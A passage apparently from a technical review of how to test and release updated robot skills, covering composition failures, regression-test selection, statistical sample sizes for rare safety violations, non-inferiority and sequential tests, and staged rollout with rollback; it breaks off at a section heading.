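Success depends much more on the column than on the row. Qin and colleagues report that swapping reach D in or out shifts success by up to 52 points, though in the table, replacing reach D with reach B cuts success by 59 points, from 71% to 12%. The average effect across all swaps was close to zero, partly because every version replaces every other, so D leaves a composition as often as it enters one. An engineer who looked only at the average would conclude that updates were harmless.

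Qin and colleagues tested whether the reach skill itself caused the effect by blending the weights of reach D with those of a weaker version in different proportions, leaving the rest of the composition unchanged. Composition success had a correlation of 0.94 with the blended skill's score in the solo test.

They also looked for a way to identify the dominant skill, reach D, without running the probe. They computed the average distance between each reach skill's actions and those of the other three versions. Reach B, which almost always failed, was the most distinctive at 3.54, and reach D ranked third at 3.35. Across all 16 skills, distance correlated with success (0.70), but reach D still ranked only seventh. Smoothness, path length and the states in which the reach phase ended didn't distinguish reach D either. When the researchers combined these behavioural measures, reach D was the least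 unusual of the four reach skills, so an alarm for odd behaviour would have picked a skill that usually fails.

The effect has appeared on only two tasks. On the second, opening a door, one grasp skill tested alone succeeded in 73.3% of episodes, while the other grasp skills succeeded in at most 3.3%. Swapping it into a composition that had never succeeded raised success to 83.3%. Only that composition gave a clear test of the grasp, and each figure comes from 30 episodes. On a simple picking task, every skill succeeded every time, so no skill was better than another. On four other tasks, training produced almost no successes, so the probe had nothing to measure.

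The door task also revealed a weakness of the probe. A place skill that scored 80.0% alone left the failing composition at 0%. Qin and colleagues explain that the robot had already failed before the place skill took over. The skill controlled the whole episode in the probe but only the last phase in the composition. The dominant reach skill is also unusual because it completed more peg insertions by itself (88%) than the best composition with a single skill swapped (83%). An ordinary reach skill cannot insert a peg at all. Engineers with a library of ordinary skills would have to test the reach skill against its own end condition, and would still not know whether the next skill could start from where it finished.

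### What the selector missed

Qin and colleagues compared the methods by how often each agreed with the reference label. The last column of the table below comes from comparing success before and after each update in their results.

| Method | Agreement | Faults missed, of 24 | Compositions run, of 48 | Largest fall missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept every update | 50.0% | 24 | 0 | 59 points |
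| Probe alone | 75.0% | 11 | 0 | 29 points |
| Full retesting | 75.0% | 12 | 48 | 5 points |
| Selector | 81.25% | 9 | 24 | 5 points or less |

Full retesting and the label use the same 100 episodes, but they sometimes disagree because full retesting allows a fall of up to 5 points and the label doesn't. All 12 of full retesting's errors are falls within that range, so the equal scores of 75.0% are poor evidence that the probe is as good as full retesting.

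The probe alone missed three large drops, of 15, 20 and 29 points, all from replacing the lift skill in composition B. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 30 episodes per test, that lift skill scored 0% when tested alone, so no replacement could have scored lower. The selector caught all three drops because the probe scores were close enough to trigger a run of the full composition.

Even these falls are uncertain, because the unchanged composition B had measured success rates of 19%, 36%, 37% and 28% in the four phases. The three falls are calculated from the 37% measurement. From 28%, they would be 6, 11 and 20 points.

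The selector's lead over full retesting is only three updates out of 48, which could easily be chance. The selector did better than choosing half of the compositions at random, which agreed with the label 75.1% of the time on average. When Qin and colleagues used one half of the episodes for the decision and the other half for the label, the selector's agreement was 68.8%, and the probe alone did slightly better. When they swapped the halves, the selector's agreement was 77.1%. The results also depend on the number of episodes. With 30 per test, full retesting agreed with the label in 87.5% of cases and the probe in only 64.6%. Success rates could then change only in steps of 3.3 points, so few of the measured falls were between 0 and 5 points.

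The selector tests half as many compositions as full retesting but uses only 17% fewer episodes, because it also probes each skill alone. Probing 16 skills for 100 episodes each takes 1,600 episodes, and testing 24 compositions takes another 2,400, for a total of 4,000 compared with 4,800 for full retesting. The reduction would be much larger in a library where each skill appears in many compositions, since one 100-episode probe could replace some of the 6,400 episodes needed to test all 64 compositions.

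If engineers used the selector as a promotion gate, it would let through nine of the 24 regressions (37.5%). Each would be small, but small losses can add up. If engineers compare each candidate only with the current version, five updates that each lose 4 percentage points can take a composition from 80% to 60% without failing the test. They can catch this decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version.

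### Skills that pass alone and fail together

The peg experiments suggest that a strong skill usually makes a strong composition, but in other experiments, skills that worked well alone failed when run in sequence. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) tested 64 ordered pairs of simulated tabletop skills, all run by the same unchanged $\pi_{0.5}$ model. The goals of the two skills in each pair involved different objects or parts. Success was 98.0% when the skills ran in isolation and 14.2% when one ran directly after another. Returning the arm to its home position between them raised success to 82.8%.

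Most of the remaining loss came from things the first skill had moved. For example, after the robot opened a drawer, its arm hit the drawer in all ten trials of pushing a plate to the stove. The experimenters then erased such objects from the camera images but left them in the simulated scene. Success rose by only 1.7 points, and collisions with these objects stayed at about 17%, so the main problem was the physical obstacle, not the unfamiliar image. Returning the arm home makes the start of the next skill more similar across compositions, which may leave the tester with fewer differences to check, but it doesn't put moved objects back.

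A tester could check the handoffs instead of whole compositions. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) proposes checking at each handoff whether the first skill met its own end condition and whether the particular next skill can start from the state it left. With four phases and four versions of each skill, there are three handoffs with 16 possible pairs each, or 48 pairs in total. A given version of the grasp skill appears in 64 full compositions but only eight pairs, four with reach skills and four with lift skills. However, testing only neighbouring pairs would miss a drawer that gets in the way two skills later.

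*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an experiment on language models, with no robots involved. Small blocks of learned parameters each taught a fixed language model one operation, such as shifting a string of digits to the left or swapping neighbouring digits. When the model had to apply two separately learned skills in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When it applied them in two calls, using the first call's result as input to the second, accuracy was 88.2% to 100%. Robot skills that run one after another are more like the two calls, so the low figure doesn't predict how often combinations of robot skills fail. That figure may be more relevant to robots whose skills share a network.

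The replacement test more closely resembles a skill update. The researchers trained skills alongside fixed partner skills until the pairs reached a median accuracy of 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. They then replaced each partner with a separately trained skill for the same operation. Accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% alone and so would have passed a solo test. The researchers added this test after seeing earlier results, and it covers only two models, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

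When the researchers repaired a failed pair by retraining one skill on eight examples of the combined task, that skill's median accuracy on its original task fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%. Mixing in examples of the original task kept that accuracy at 88.9% or more. In a larger repair experiment on one model, retrained skills reached 90.4% with the partners used in the repair but only 10.4% with a partner left out of it. Engineers who repair a combination of robot skills would be wise to retest the edited skill alone and with its other partners before releasing the repair.

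### Keeping old planners compatible with new skills

Engineers can also try to prevent updates from breaking skill combinations. *Policy Compatible Skill Incremental Learning via Lazy Learning Interface* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes SIL-C, a software layer between a learned planner and its skill library. The planner selects a skill by its library number, and SIL-C checks whether that skill suits the current situation before the robot runs it.

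The layer first uses demonstrations of the task to predict the next subgoal $g$, such as the kettle standing on the burner. It then compares $g$ with the subgoals in the requested skill's training data, which it has grouped into clusters:

$$d_z(g)=\min_k \sqrt{(g-\mu_{z,k})^{\top}\Sigma_{z,k}^{-1}(g-\mu_{z,k})}$$

Here $\mu_{z,k}$ and $\Sigma_{z,k}$ are the centre and spread of cluster $k$ for skill $z$. The requested skill runs if $d_z(g)$ is below a threshold meant to include 99% of a cluster's members. Otherwise, the layer selects from the requested skill and all skills that fit the subgoal, and runs the one whose usual starting states are closest to the current state. The threshold check is called skill validation, and the selection is called skill hooking.

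Lee and colleagues tested SIL-C in a simulated kitchen. They trained planners for 24 tasks, then added skills in three further rounds without retraining the planners. Scores are rewards as a percentage of the maximum, and the last column gives the average change from the initial score.

| How the skills were updated | Initial score | Change after later updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning the shared skill network | 45.0% | −36.9 points |
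| Fine-tuning with replay of old data | 46.8% | −19.7 points |
| Adding separate parameters for new skills | 45.0% | +2.6 points |
| Adding separate parameters, with SIL-C | 52.9% | +18.6 points |

Adding parameters instead of overwriting old ones was enough to prevent the loss, so comparing the first and last rows would give SIL-C too much credit. SIL-C's contribution was to let old planners benefit from new skills. In one example, an old planner had no skill for moving the kettle, so the layer redirected its request to a skill added later.

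Because of this redirection, adding skills to the library can change which composition the robot runs, even if the planner stays the same. A composition that passed last month may therefore no longer be the one in use, so test logs should record the skill that actually ran as well as the one the planner requested. If no skill fits the subgoal, SIL-C runs the requested skill anyway, whereas a safety-focused designer might make the robot stop instead. Lee and colleagues measured rewards but not violations, so their results can't show whether the redirected skills followed the safety rules.

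### When the fault is a violation

The selector was also built around task success. Qin and colleagues call a method "unsafe" in the software sense if it misses a drop in success. A reach skill that completed more insertions by swinging the arm faster or pushing the peg harder would pass the probe and the full retest, and therefore the selector.

Engineers could replace the success rate with the violation rate and reject a candidate when violations rise. With the published settings, though, the selector would still accept some dangerous updates. Suppose the incumbent breaks a rule in 1% of episodes and the candidate in 4%, both alone and in the composition. The probe scores differ by 3 points, so the selector runs the full composition. Violations again rise by 3 points, which is within the 5-point tolerance, so the selector accepts a skill that breaks rules four times as often. A tolerance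 of half a point would be more suitable, but 100 episodes are far too few to measure a difference that small.

Violations also combine differently from successes. One excellent reach skill rescued several poor compositions, but no skill can undo a violation by another. If every skill runs in every episode and the risks are independent, the share of episodes with a violation is

$$V = 1-\prod_{k=1}^{4}(1-v_k)$$

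where $v_k$ is the chance that skill $k$ breaks a rule. With four skills at 1% each, $V$ is 3.9%. If an update raises one of them to 5%, $V$ becomes 7.8%, however well the other three skills behave.

Like the drops discussed earlier, violations can increase because a skill runs more often. Suppose the place skill exceeds a force limit in 5% of the episodes in which it runs. If a better reach skill lets it run in 75% of episodes instead of 20%, the violation occurs in 3.75% of all episodes instead of 1%, although the place skill hasn't changed.

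The solo probe would also miss collisions like those in the tabletop experiment, because it starts from a tidy scene with no open drawer.

Engineers can look for some dangerous combinations without running them. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of software agents, lists what each skill can do and searches for forbidden pairs, such as a skill that reads files and one that sends data over the network. The 651 skills that passed individual checks formed 211,575 pairs, too many to test by hand but searchable by a program. A similar list for a kitchen robot might flag the pairing of a skill that leaves a burner on with one that puts a towel on the stove, but only if somebody had recorded both effects.

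*AEROS* (2026) makes the stronger claim that safety need not depend on which skills a robot has installed. In its design, a single shield covers every skill, so fewer combinations should need testing for simple rules such as a speed limit. But the grip-force candidate described earlier passed every check on its individual actions and still made the system harder to recover.

Engineers who use a selector can still record violations in every composition they run, with little extra effort. They can also choose some compositions for a full test based on how much harm a violation could do, regardless of the probe result. For example, they would fully test a composition in which the robot carries boiling water past a person after every update to one of its skills, even if the new version of that skill did very well when tested alone.

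## How many trials a safety comparison needs

A robot that breaks a rule in 2% of episodes will, more often than not, complete a 30-episode test without a violation. Violations are usually much rarer than task failures, so a test large enough to show that a candidate succeeds more often may be far too small to show that it has become more dangerous.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a robot breaks a rule in a share $v$ of its episodes, and one episode doesn't affect the next. The chance of $n$ episodes in a row without a violation is $(1-v)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a result this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

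$$(1-v)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Engineers need more episodes to support the same claim if they allow for violations. Ruling out a violation rate of 1% takes 473 episodes with one violation and 628 with two. They must choose the number of episodes and the number of permitted violations before the test starts. If they plan 299 episodes, see a violation and then extend the test to 473, they give the robot a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

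The same rule works for operating time. If a robot runs for $T$ hours without a violation, the upper limit on its violation rate is about $3/T$ per hour, so ruling out a rate of one violation per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a violation. In either case, the test has to resemble the robot's normal work. If the arm lifts the same box from the same spot 299 times, those trials give little evidence about other boxes.

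### Comparing two versions

In the invented warehouse example, retraining raised the grasp skill's success rate from 80% to 88% and its violation rate from 1% to 2%. To compare two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the engineers need roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

episodes of each version. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The squared term is then about 7.85:

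$$n_{\text{success}} = \frac{7.85\,(0.16+0.1056)}{0.08^2} \approx 330 \qquad n_{\text{violation}} = \frac{7.85\,(0.0099+0.0196)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

Detecting the doubled violation rate therefore takes about seven times as many episodes as detecting the gain in success. If each episode and its reset took two minutes, running 2,300 episodes of each version on one robot would take about 150 hours in total.

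With 330 episodes per version, the engineers would have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement but only about an 18% chance of detecting the doubled violation rate. With 30 episodes, the candidate, whose violation rate is 2%, would show no violations about 55% of the time ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$).

### Giving both versions the same starting states

If testers run both versions from the same starting states, as in the paired swaps described earlier, they can analyse the pairs with McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs in which the two versions gave different results. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the incumbent broke a rule, and $c$ the number in which only the candidate did. If the versions are equally safe, each of these pairs is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. For unequal $b$ and $c$, the exact two-sided p-value, which is the probability of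 a split at least this uneven, is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the incumbent has 10 violations and the candidate has 20. If both versions had violations from eight of the same starting states, then $b=2$, $c=12$ and $p$ is 0.013. If they had none from the same starting state, then $b=10$, $c=20$ and $p$ is 0.099. Only the first result would be significant at the usual 5% level, even though the totals are the same.

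Pairing helps more when the incumbent and the candidate commit violations in the same states. If every state that causes a violation by the incumbent also causes one by the candidate, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 780 pairs. If the violations are unrelated, it takes about 2,300 pairs, the same as an unpaired test. The test also needs at least six pairs with different results, all favoring the same system, before $p$ can fall below 5%. With unrelated violations at these rates, engineers would have to run about 200 pairs to expect six that differ in either direction.

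A high p-value from only a few differing pairs is weak evidence that two methods are equally accurate. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, used McNemar's test to compare the solo probe with full retesting over 48 update decisions. The methods differed in accuracy on eight decisions, and each was right on four, giving a p-value of 1. Only an 8–0 split would have reached the 5% threshold.

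Pairing also works only if the random seed fixes the scene. In the simulated system with the step counter, Qin and colleagues found that the training code did not pass its seed to the environments, so two runs with the same seed could have different object positions and sensor noise. If a test program had a similar fault, testers would analyse unmatched trials as pairs. On a real robot, somebody has to put the objects back by hand, so the two starts are only approximately the same.

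### Showing that a candidate is not much worse

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two versions are equally safe and checks whether the data contradict this. It suits engineers who want to prove an improvement, but it is a poor basis for a safety gate. A test with very few trials will rarely detect a real difference, and the engineers may take "no significant difference" as permission to release.

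Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests for this problem. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains that such a test assumes the new treatment is unacceptably worse until the data rule that out. For a robot, the engineers first choose a margin $\Delta$, the largest rise in the violation rate they would accept. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the candidate's rate minus the incumbent's, and approve the candidate only if the whole interval lies below $\Delta$. A test with few trials gives a wide interval, so the candidate fails.

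If both versions really have the same violation rate $v$, the number of episodes per version for an 80% chance of approval is about

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2v(1-v)}{\Delta^2}$$

At a rate of 1%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,550 episodes per version, and a margin of half a point takes about 6,200. A wide margin requires fewer episodes, but it could let a much more dangerous candidate through, as could the skill selector's 5-point tolerance.

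A candidate can pass such a test even when the data show that it is more dangerous than the incumbent. This happens, for example, if the margin is one point and the interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 0.8 points. Schumi and Wittes describe the same situation in drug trials.

They also point out that careless work makes non-inferiority easier to show. In their example, a faulty randomisation gives both groups the same mixture of treatments, so the groups look alike. The same would happen in a robot trial if the test program loaded the incumbent's weights in half of the candidate's episodes. A true rise from 1% to 2% would then look like a rise to 1.5%. Before a non-inferiority test, engineers should therefore check that the program can detect a version they already know to be worse.

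A gate can require improvement in addition to this test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) counts an update as acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one. The retrained grasp skill succeeds more often, but its true violation rate would be unacceptable with a margin of half a point.

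### Stopping early

Engineers want to stop a test as soon as the answer is clear, especially on a real robot. But they can't just repeat an ordinary significance test after every few episodes, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks, each with a 5% threshold, raise the overall false-alarm rate to about 14%.

Sequential tests account for these repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called STEP. The evaluator first chooses a maximum number of trials and an overall false-alarm rate, and software divides that rate among the trials. With a 5% rate and at most 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the permitted false-alarm rate. For every possible pair of success counts, the software works out in advance whether to stop or continue.

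Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each on a real two-armed robot. The sequential test STEP would have needed only 19 to 23 trials per version to tell them apart, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Early stopping didn't help when the gap was small. Two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and none of the sequential tests reached a decision. The formula for comparing two rates suggests that detecting a gap of this size takes about 490 trials per policy.

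In one simulated comparison of a rare outcome, one policy never stacked the cubes and the other succeeded in 3% of trials. With a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, STEP took 225 trials per policy to detect the difference, while two other sequential methods took 329 and 417. A difference between 0% and 3% is easier to detect than one between 1% and 2%, because a single success shows that the second policy can do the task.

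A later method, N-SCORE, works with any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task completed. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with an evidence score $X_0 = 1$ and update it after each pair of trials:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\big[1 + \xi_{n-1}(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big]$$

To test for a rise in violations, let $r_1$ be 1 if the candidate breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and let $r_0$ be the same for the incumbent. The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how much one pair of trials can change the score, and the software chooses it using only earlier trials. If the candidate is no more dangerous than the incumbent, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20, which would be a false alarm, is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check the score after every trial and stop when it reaches 20.

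With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the candidate breaks a rule multiplies the score by 1.5, so eight such pairs with none in the other direction would raise it above 20. A pair in which neither version breaks a rule leaves the score unchanged, and about 97% of pairs are like this if the two versions break rules independently, at rates of 1% and 2%. Even with the best fixed value of $\xi$, about 0.34, reaching 20 would then take around 1,700 pairs on average.

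Snyder and colleagues report that N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test, and up to 50% fewer than a sequential test that recorded only success or failure. Those savings come from task-performance scores. Recording how far the robot exceeded a safety limit, instead of only whether it did, would save fewer trials because most episodes would still score zero. The robot's distance from a person varies between episodes even when nobody gets hurt, so scoring that distance may be a better use of the method.

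Early stopping can also undermine a safety test when engineers measure success and violations in the same trials. If they stop the towel test after 20 trials because the success gap is clear, and they have seen no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is still 14%. They should stop early if the candidate proves more dangerous, but finish the safety test before approving it.

### Looking for rare violations on purpose

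Suppose thin-walled boxes make up 5% of the warehouse's stock, and the gripper exceeds its force limit only on these boxes. The incumbent exceeds it on 20% of them and the candidate on 40%, so their overall rates are 1% and 2%. If the engineers test only thin-walled boxes, they need about 80 episodes per version to detect the difference, instead of 2,300.

They can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each result. This is importance sampling:

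$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ contains a violation and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often its conditions occur in normal work, and $q(x_i)$ is how often they occur in the test. If half the test episodes use thin-walled boxes, each of those episodes has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each episode with an ordinary box has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. In 160 episodes, the incumbent would have about 16 violations, all on thin-walled boxes. The estimate would be 16 × 0.1/160 = 1%, which matches its violation rate in normal work.

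The large weights can let a single event change the estimate substantially. If the incumbent also crushed one ordinary box, its estimated rate would rise by 1.9/160, or about 1.2 percentage points, and more than double. Testing only thin-walled boxes would avoid this problem but miss any new fault that affects ordinary boxes. Setting the weights also requires knowing how common thin-walled boxes are. If they were really 10% of the stock, both overall rates would be twice as high, although the candidate's would still be double the incumbent's.

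When engineers don't know which conditions are dangerous, they can use adversarial search. A program runs an episode in simulation, records the smallest safety margin, and changes the conditions to make the margin smaller next time. It might move a box, make it heavier or reduce the friction until the robot breaks a rule. Like counting near misses, the search works best when the margin shrinks gradually, so it suits distances better than contact forces.

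The share of searched episodes with a violation is not a violation rate, because the search program chose those episodes for being dangerous. As with the failures collected for recovery tests, engineers should search for failures equally in both versions, then run both versions on every case found. They can keep these cases for testing later updates. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the robot is safe, since another search program might find failures that this one missed.

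### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated trials take less human effort than real ones, but their violation rate may be wrong. One way to correct it is to test some scenes both in simulation and on the robot. Let $s$ be the simulated result and $r$ the real one, each 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With $N$ simulated trials and $n$ scenes tested both ways, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-s_i)$$

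The first average gives the simulated rate, and the second corrects it by the average error in the matched scenes.

This can work well for common outcomes. Suppose a skill succeeds in 80% of real episodes, and the simulator gives the wrong result in 10% of scenes, split evenly between false successes and false failures. With plenty of simulated trials, the engineers would need about three-eighths fewer real trials for the same precision. For a violation rate of 2%, this simple correction would help only if the simulator were wrong in fewer than about 2% of scenes. That would be hard to achieve, given that Sun and colleagues' programs succeeded much less often on the real robot than in simulation.

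Simulation also can't rule out violations that occur only on the real robot. Fifty real episodes without a violation leave an upper limit of 5.8% on the violation rate. A million clean simulated episodes don't lower that limit unless the engineers make an assumption about the simulator's errors, which they would have to justify.

Simulated results can still help engineers decide how to allocate real trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to ranking several policies. Five policies form ten pairs, and a simple correction would divide a 5% error limit equally, allowing 0.5% for each pair. AnyRank gives more of the limit to pairs that look easy to separate in simulation. Once it has decided which policy in a pair is better, it passes that pair's share to the undecided pairs. Engineers must fix the initial shares before the real trials begin.

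A misleading simulator can make AnyRank use more real trials, but it doesn't raise the chance of a wrong ranking above the chosen limit. Badithela and colleagues report that it used up to 50% fewer real trials than other methods with the same kind of guarantee. AnyRank ranks policies by average performance, so engineers could apply it to a violation score, but they would still need enough real trials to see the violations.

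### How small tolerances add up

Small rises in violations can add up over a series of updates, just as small losses of success can. If a gate allows each candidate a 10% relative rise over the incumbent's violation rate, then after $k$ updates the rate can reach

$$v_k = v_0\,(1+0.10)^k$$

If a test allows the violation rate to rise by 10% of its previous value at each update, ten updates can multiply the rate by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. A robot that began with violations in 1% of episodes could then have them in 2.6% without any update exceeding the tolerance.

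Medical researchers call the same effect biocreep. Schumi and Wittes describe a drug B that a trial finds not much worse than drug A, and a drug C that a later trial finds not much worse than B. If the margins for "not much worse" are too wide, C may be worse than a placebo. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses trials of migraine drugs, recommends basing the margins at least partly on the original trials that compared the reference drug with a placebo.

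For a robot, the equivalent is to keep a fixed reference version and require every candidate to satisfy $v_k \le 1.1\,v_0$. This also makes the drift easier to detect. An ordinary two-version test needs about 163,000 episodes per version to detect a single rise from 1% to 1.1%, but about 1,100 to detect the accumulated rise from 1% to 2.6%. Engineers who compare only neighbouring versions may therefore never run a test large enough to notice the decline.

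Feng and colleagues simulated the problem for medical software that sorts patients into two groups. They measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), each with a margin of 5 percentage points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. After two updates, both were 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version kept approving them, and both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start.

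Comparing updates only with the first version has a different weakness, since an update can lose much of what the software has gained and still be acceptable next to the original. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The policy that compared each update with the first version performed about as badly as approving everything. Similarly, if a robot had cut its violation rate from 1% to 0.5%, an update could more than double the rate to 1.1% and still be within 10% of the original.

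Feng and colleagues controlled both kinds of decline by comparing each update with every previously approved version. A robotics team with many old versions could instead compare each candidate with the incumbent and a fixed reference, and replace the reference only when a new version has proved safer. The team also has to limit errors that build up over repeated tests. If ten unacceptable candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

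These error limits assume that conditions stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for a series of tests lose their guarantee when the data change over time. If the warehouse starts handling glass bottles, the reference version's old score no longer shows how it would perform. The engineers need to keep the reference version working so that they can rerun it beside each candidate.

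### A gate and a rollback detector under test

Qin and colleagues tested a promotion gate and an automatic rollback on the simulated two-armed peg task. They trained the skills for 13 rounds in each of four runs, using a different random seed each time. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, they replaced the newly trained candidate with a deliberately damaged one, making twelve planted regressions in all. They damaged each candidate by adding random noise to its network weights, with a spread half that of the weights.

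They compared three ways of handling new versions. The first released every candidate. The second, a gate, ran the candidate and the incumbent for 30 new episodes each and released the candidate only if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's. The third released every candidate but restored the previous version if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

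| Release rule | Planted regressions | Average loss of reward when planted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release everything | All 12 went into use | 14.5% |
| Gate | All 12 rejected | None |
| Release, then roll back | All 12 went into use; 9 reversed | 17.6% |

The gate caught all twelve bad candidates, but this was close to guaranteed, because Qin and colleagues had chosen the amount of noise so that the damage would be well above the gate's 10% margin. The candidates turned out to be 16.0% to 36.4% worse. Even if the twelve cases were independent, the formula for clean tests would give an upper limit of 22% on the share of such regressions that the gate misses.

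The gate also rejected 22.5% of the clean candidates, those without added noise. The rate was 0% in two runs, 40% in another and 50% in the fourth, so engineers couldn't use the average to predict how many updates they would lose. Some of the rejected candidates may have been worse, because ordinary training can also damage a skill. The experiment had no independent measure of their quality, so the 22.5% is not a false-alarm rate.

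The rollback detector caught all three regressions in three of the runs and none in the fourth. In that run, the reward fell by 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the detector's 15% tolerance. The detector never reversed a clean update. Without the gate or the rollback, further training usually restored the reward after about one round, but one of the twelve drops lasted until the end of its observation period.

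In a follow-up test, Qin and colleagues added different amounts of noise to the final skills from each of the four runs, with three trials per amount and run. The detector never reacted when the noise was at most 0.2 times the spread of the weights. It reacted in five of twelve trials at 0.35 and in eleven of twelve at the original 0.5. All five reactions at 0.35 came from two of the runs, so the detector can react to noise in one trained skill and miss the same amount in another.

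All of these results concern reward, which measured task progress in this experiment. The gate did not count violations, so, like the skill selector, it could have missed a rise in them. Counting violations instead over the same 30 episodes would not solve the problem. A gate that rejected any candidate with more violations than the incumbent would reject the grasp candidate with the doubled violation rate only 36% of the time, and it would reject a candidate exactly as safe as the incumbent 20% of the time.

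## Releasing an updated skill in stages

Realistic tests give engineers better evidence about a candidate, but a bad candidate also has more chances to cause damage in them. Software companies manage this trade-off by releasing updates in stages. In a canary release, they might send 1% of a website's visitors to the new version while the old one serves everyone else, and switch those visitors back if errors rise. This doesn't work on a robot arm, because two versions of a skill can't drive the same motors at once.

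In *Governed Capability Evolution*, which also contains the grip-force example, Qin and colleagues adapt staged release to robots. Their pipeline has seven stages:

| Stage | What goes in | What the software compares | What stops the candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | The candidate, its origin, permissions, dependencies and estimated risk | Nothing yet | The planner can't call it yet |
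| Compatibility checks | Both versions' declarations, the robot's rules and recorded runs | Interface, policy coverage, behaviour and recovery | A broken interface or missing rules; other problems restrict it to further testing |
| Sandbox | Standard tasks, then noise, delays and missing tools | Success, violations, anomalies, retries and recovery | Poor results under test |
| Shadow run | The inputs the incumbent is receiving | The two versions' outputs and alerts | Outputs that differ too much, or new alerts |
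| Gated activation | All earlier results and the robot's setting | Results against the limits for that setting | A failed limit or a person's refusal |
| Monitoring | Records of the candidate's work | Success, warnings, anomalies and interventions against limits | A crossed limit |
| Rollback | An alarm and the stored incumbent | Whether the robot works safely again | Removal, or a return to testing |

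### Registration and the four checks

Suppose engineers have retrained a skill for opening drawers. When they register the new version, the registry stores it but doesn't add it to the list of skills the planner can call. The registry also keeps older versions so that engineers can restore them. Each version has a manifest, a file that lists its inputs, outputs, permissions, dependencies and recovery arrangements.

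The interface check compares the two manifests. If the incumbent needs only the position of the handle and the candidate also needs the drawer's weight, the existing planner can't call the candidate correctly, so the software rejects it. Version numbers are a poor substitute for this check. Qin and colleagues cite research finding that about a third of software library releases broke existing programs despite their version labels.

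The meaning of a command can change while the manifest stays the same, as in the earlier example of the recomputed action scale. An interface check that compares only declared formats would pass a candidate with this change.

The policy check tests whether the robot's existing rules cover everything the candidate may do. It calculates coverage, the share of the candidate's possible types of action that at least one rule limits. If the new drawer skill lets the robot pull, push or brace itself against the cabinet, but rules exist only for pulling and pushing, coverage is two-thirds. The candidate fails if coverage is too low or if any high-risk action has no rule. It may also fail or need approval if it requests broader permissions, such as direct control of the motors. But coverage doesn't show that the software enforcing a rule works. For example, the shield described earlier, which stopped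 the robot, could have counted as full coverage.

The behaviour check, which belongs to the second stage, compares the six-number summaries described earlier. It needs recorded runs of the candidate from the sandbox or the shadow run, so it can't finish before those later stages begin. A candidate that fails stays in testing and doesn't have to be rejected outright.

The recovery check tests whether the robot could cope if the candidate failed. The old version must still load, any fallback skill must still work, and the robot must still be able to stop safely. The monitor must also detect the candidate's failures. If the new drawer skill reports a jam under a different error name, a monitor that checks only for the old name may miss it.

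The paper gives two different rules for a candidate with weak recovery. The main text allows activation with a rollback ready, while the procedure in the appendix sends the candidate to a shadow run. The appendix rule is more cautious because the candidate doesn't control the robot during a shadow run.

### What a shadow run can miss

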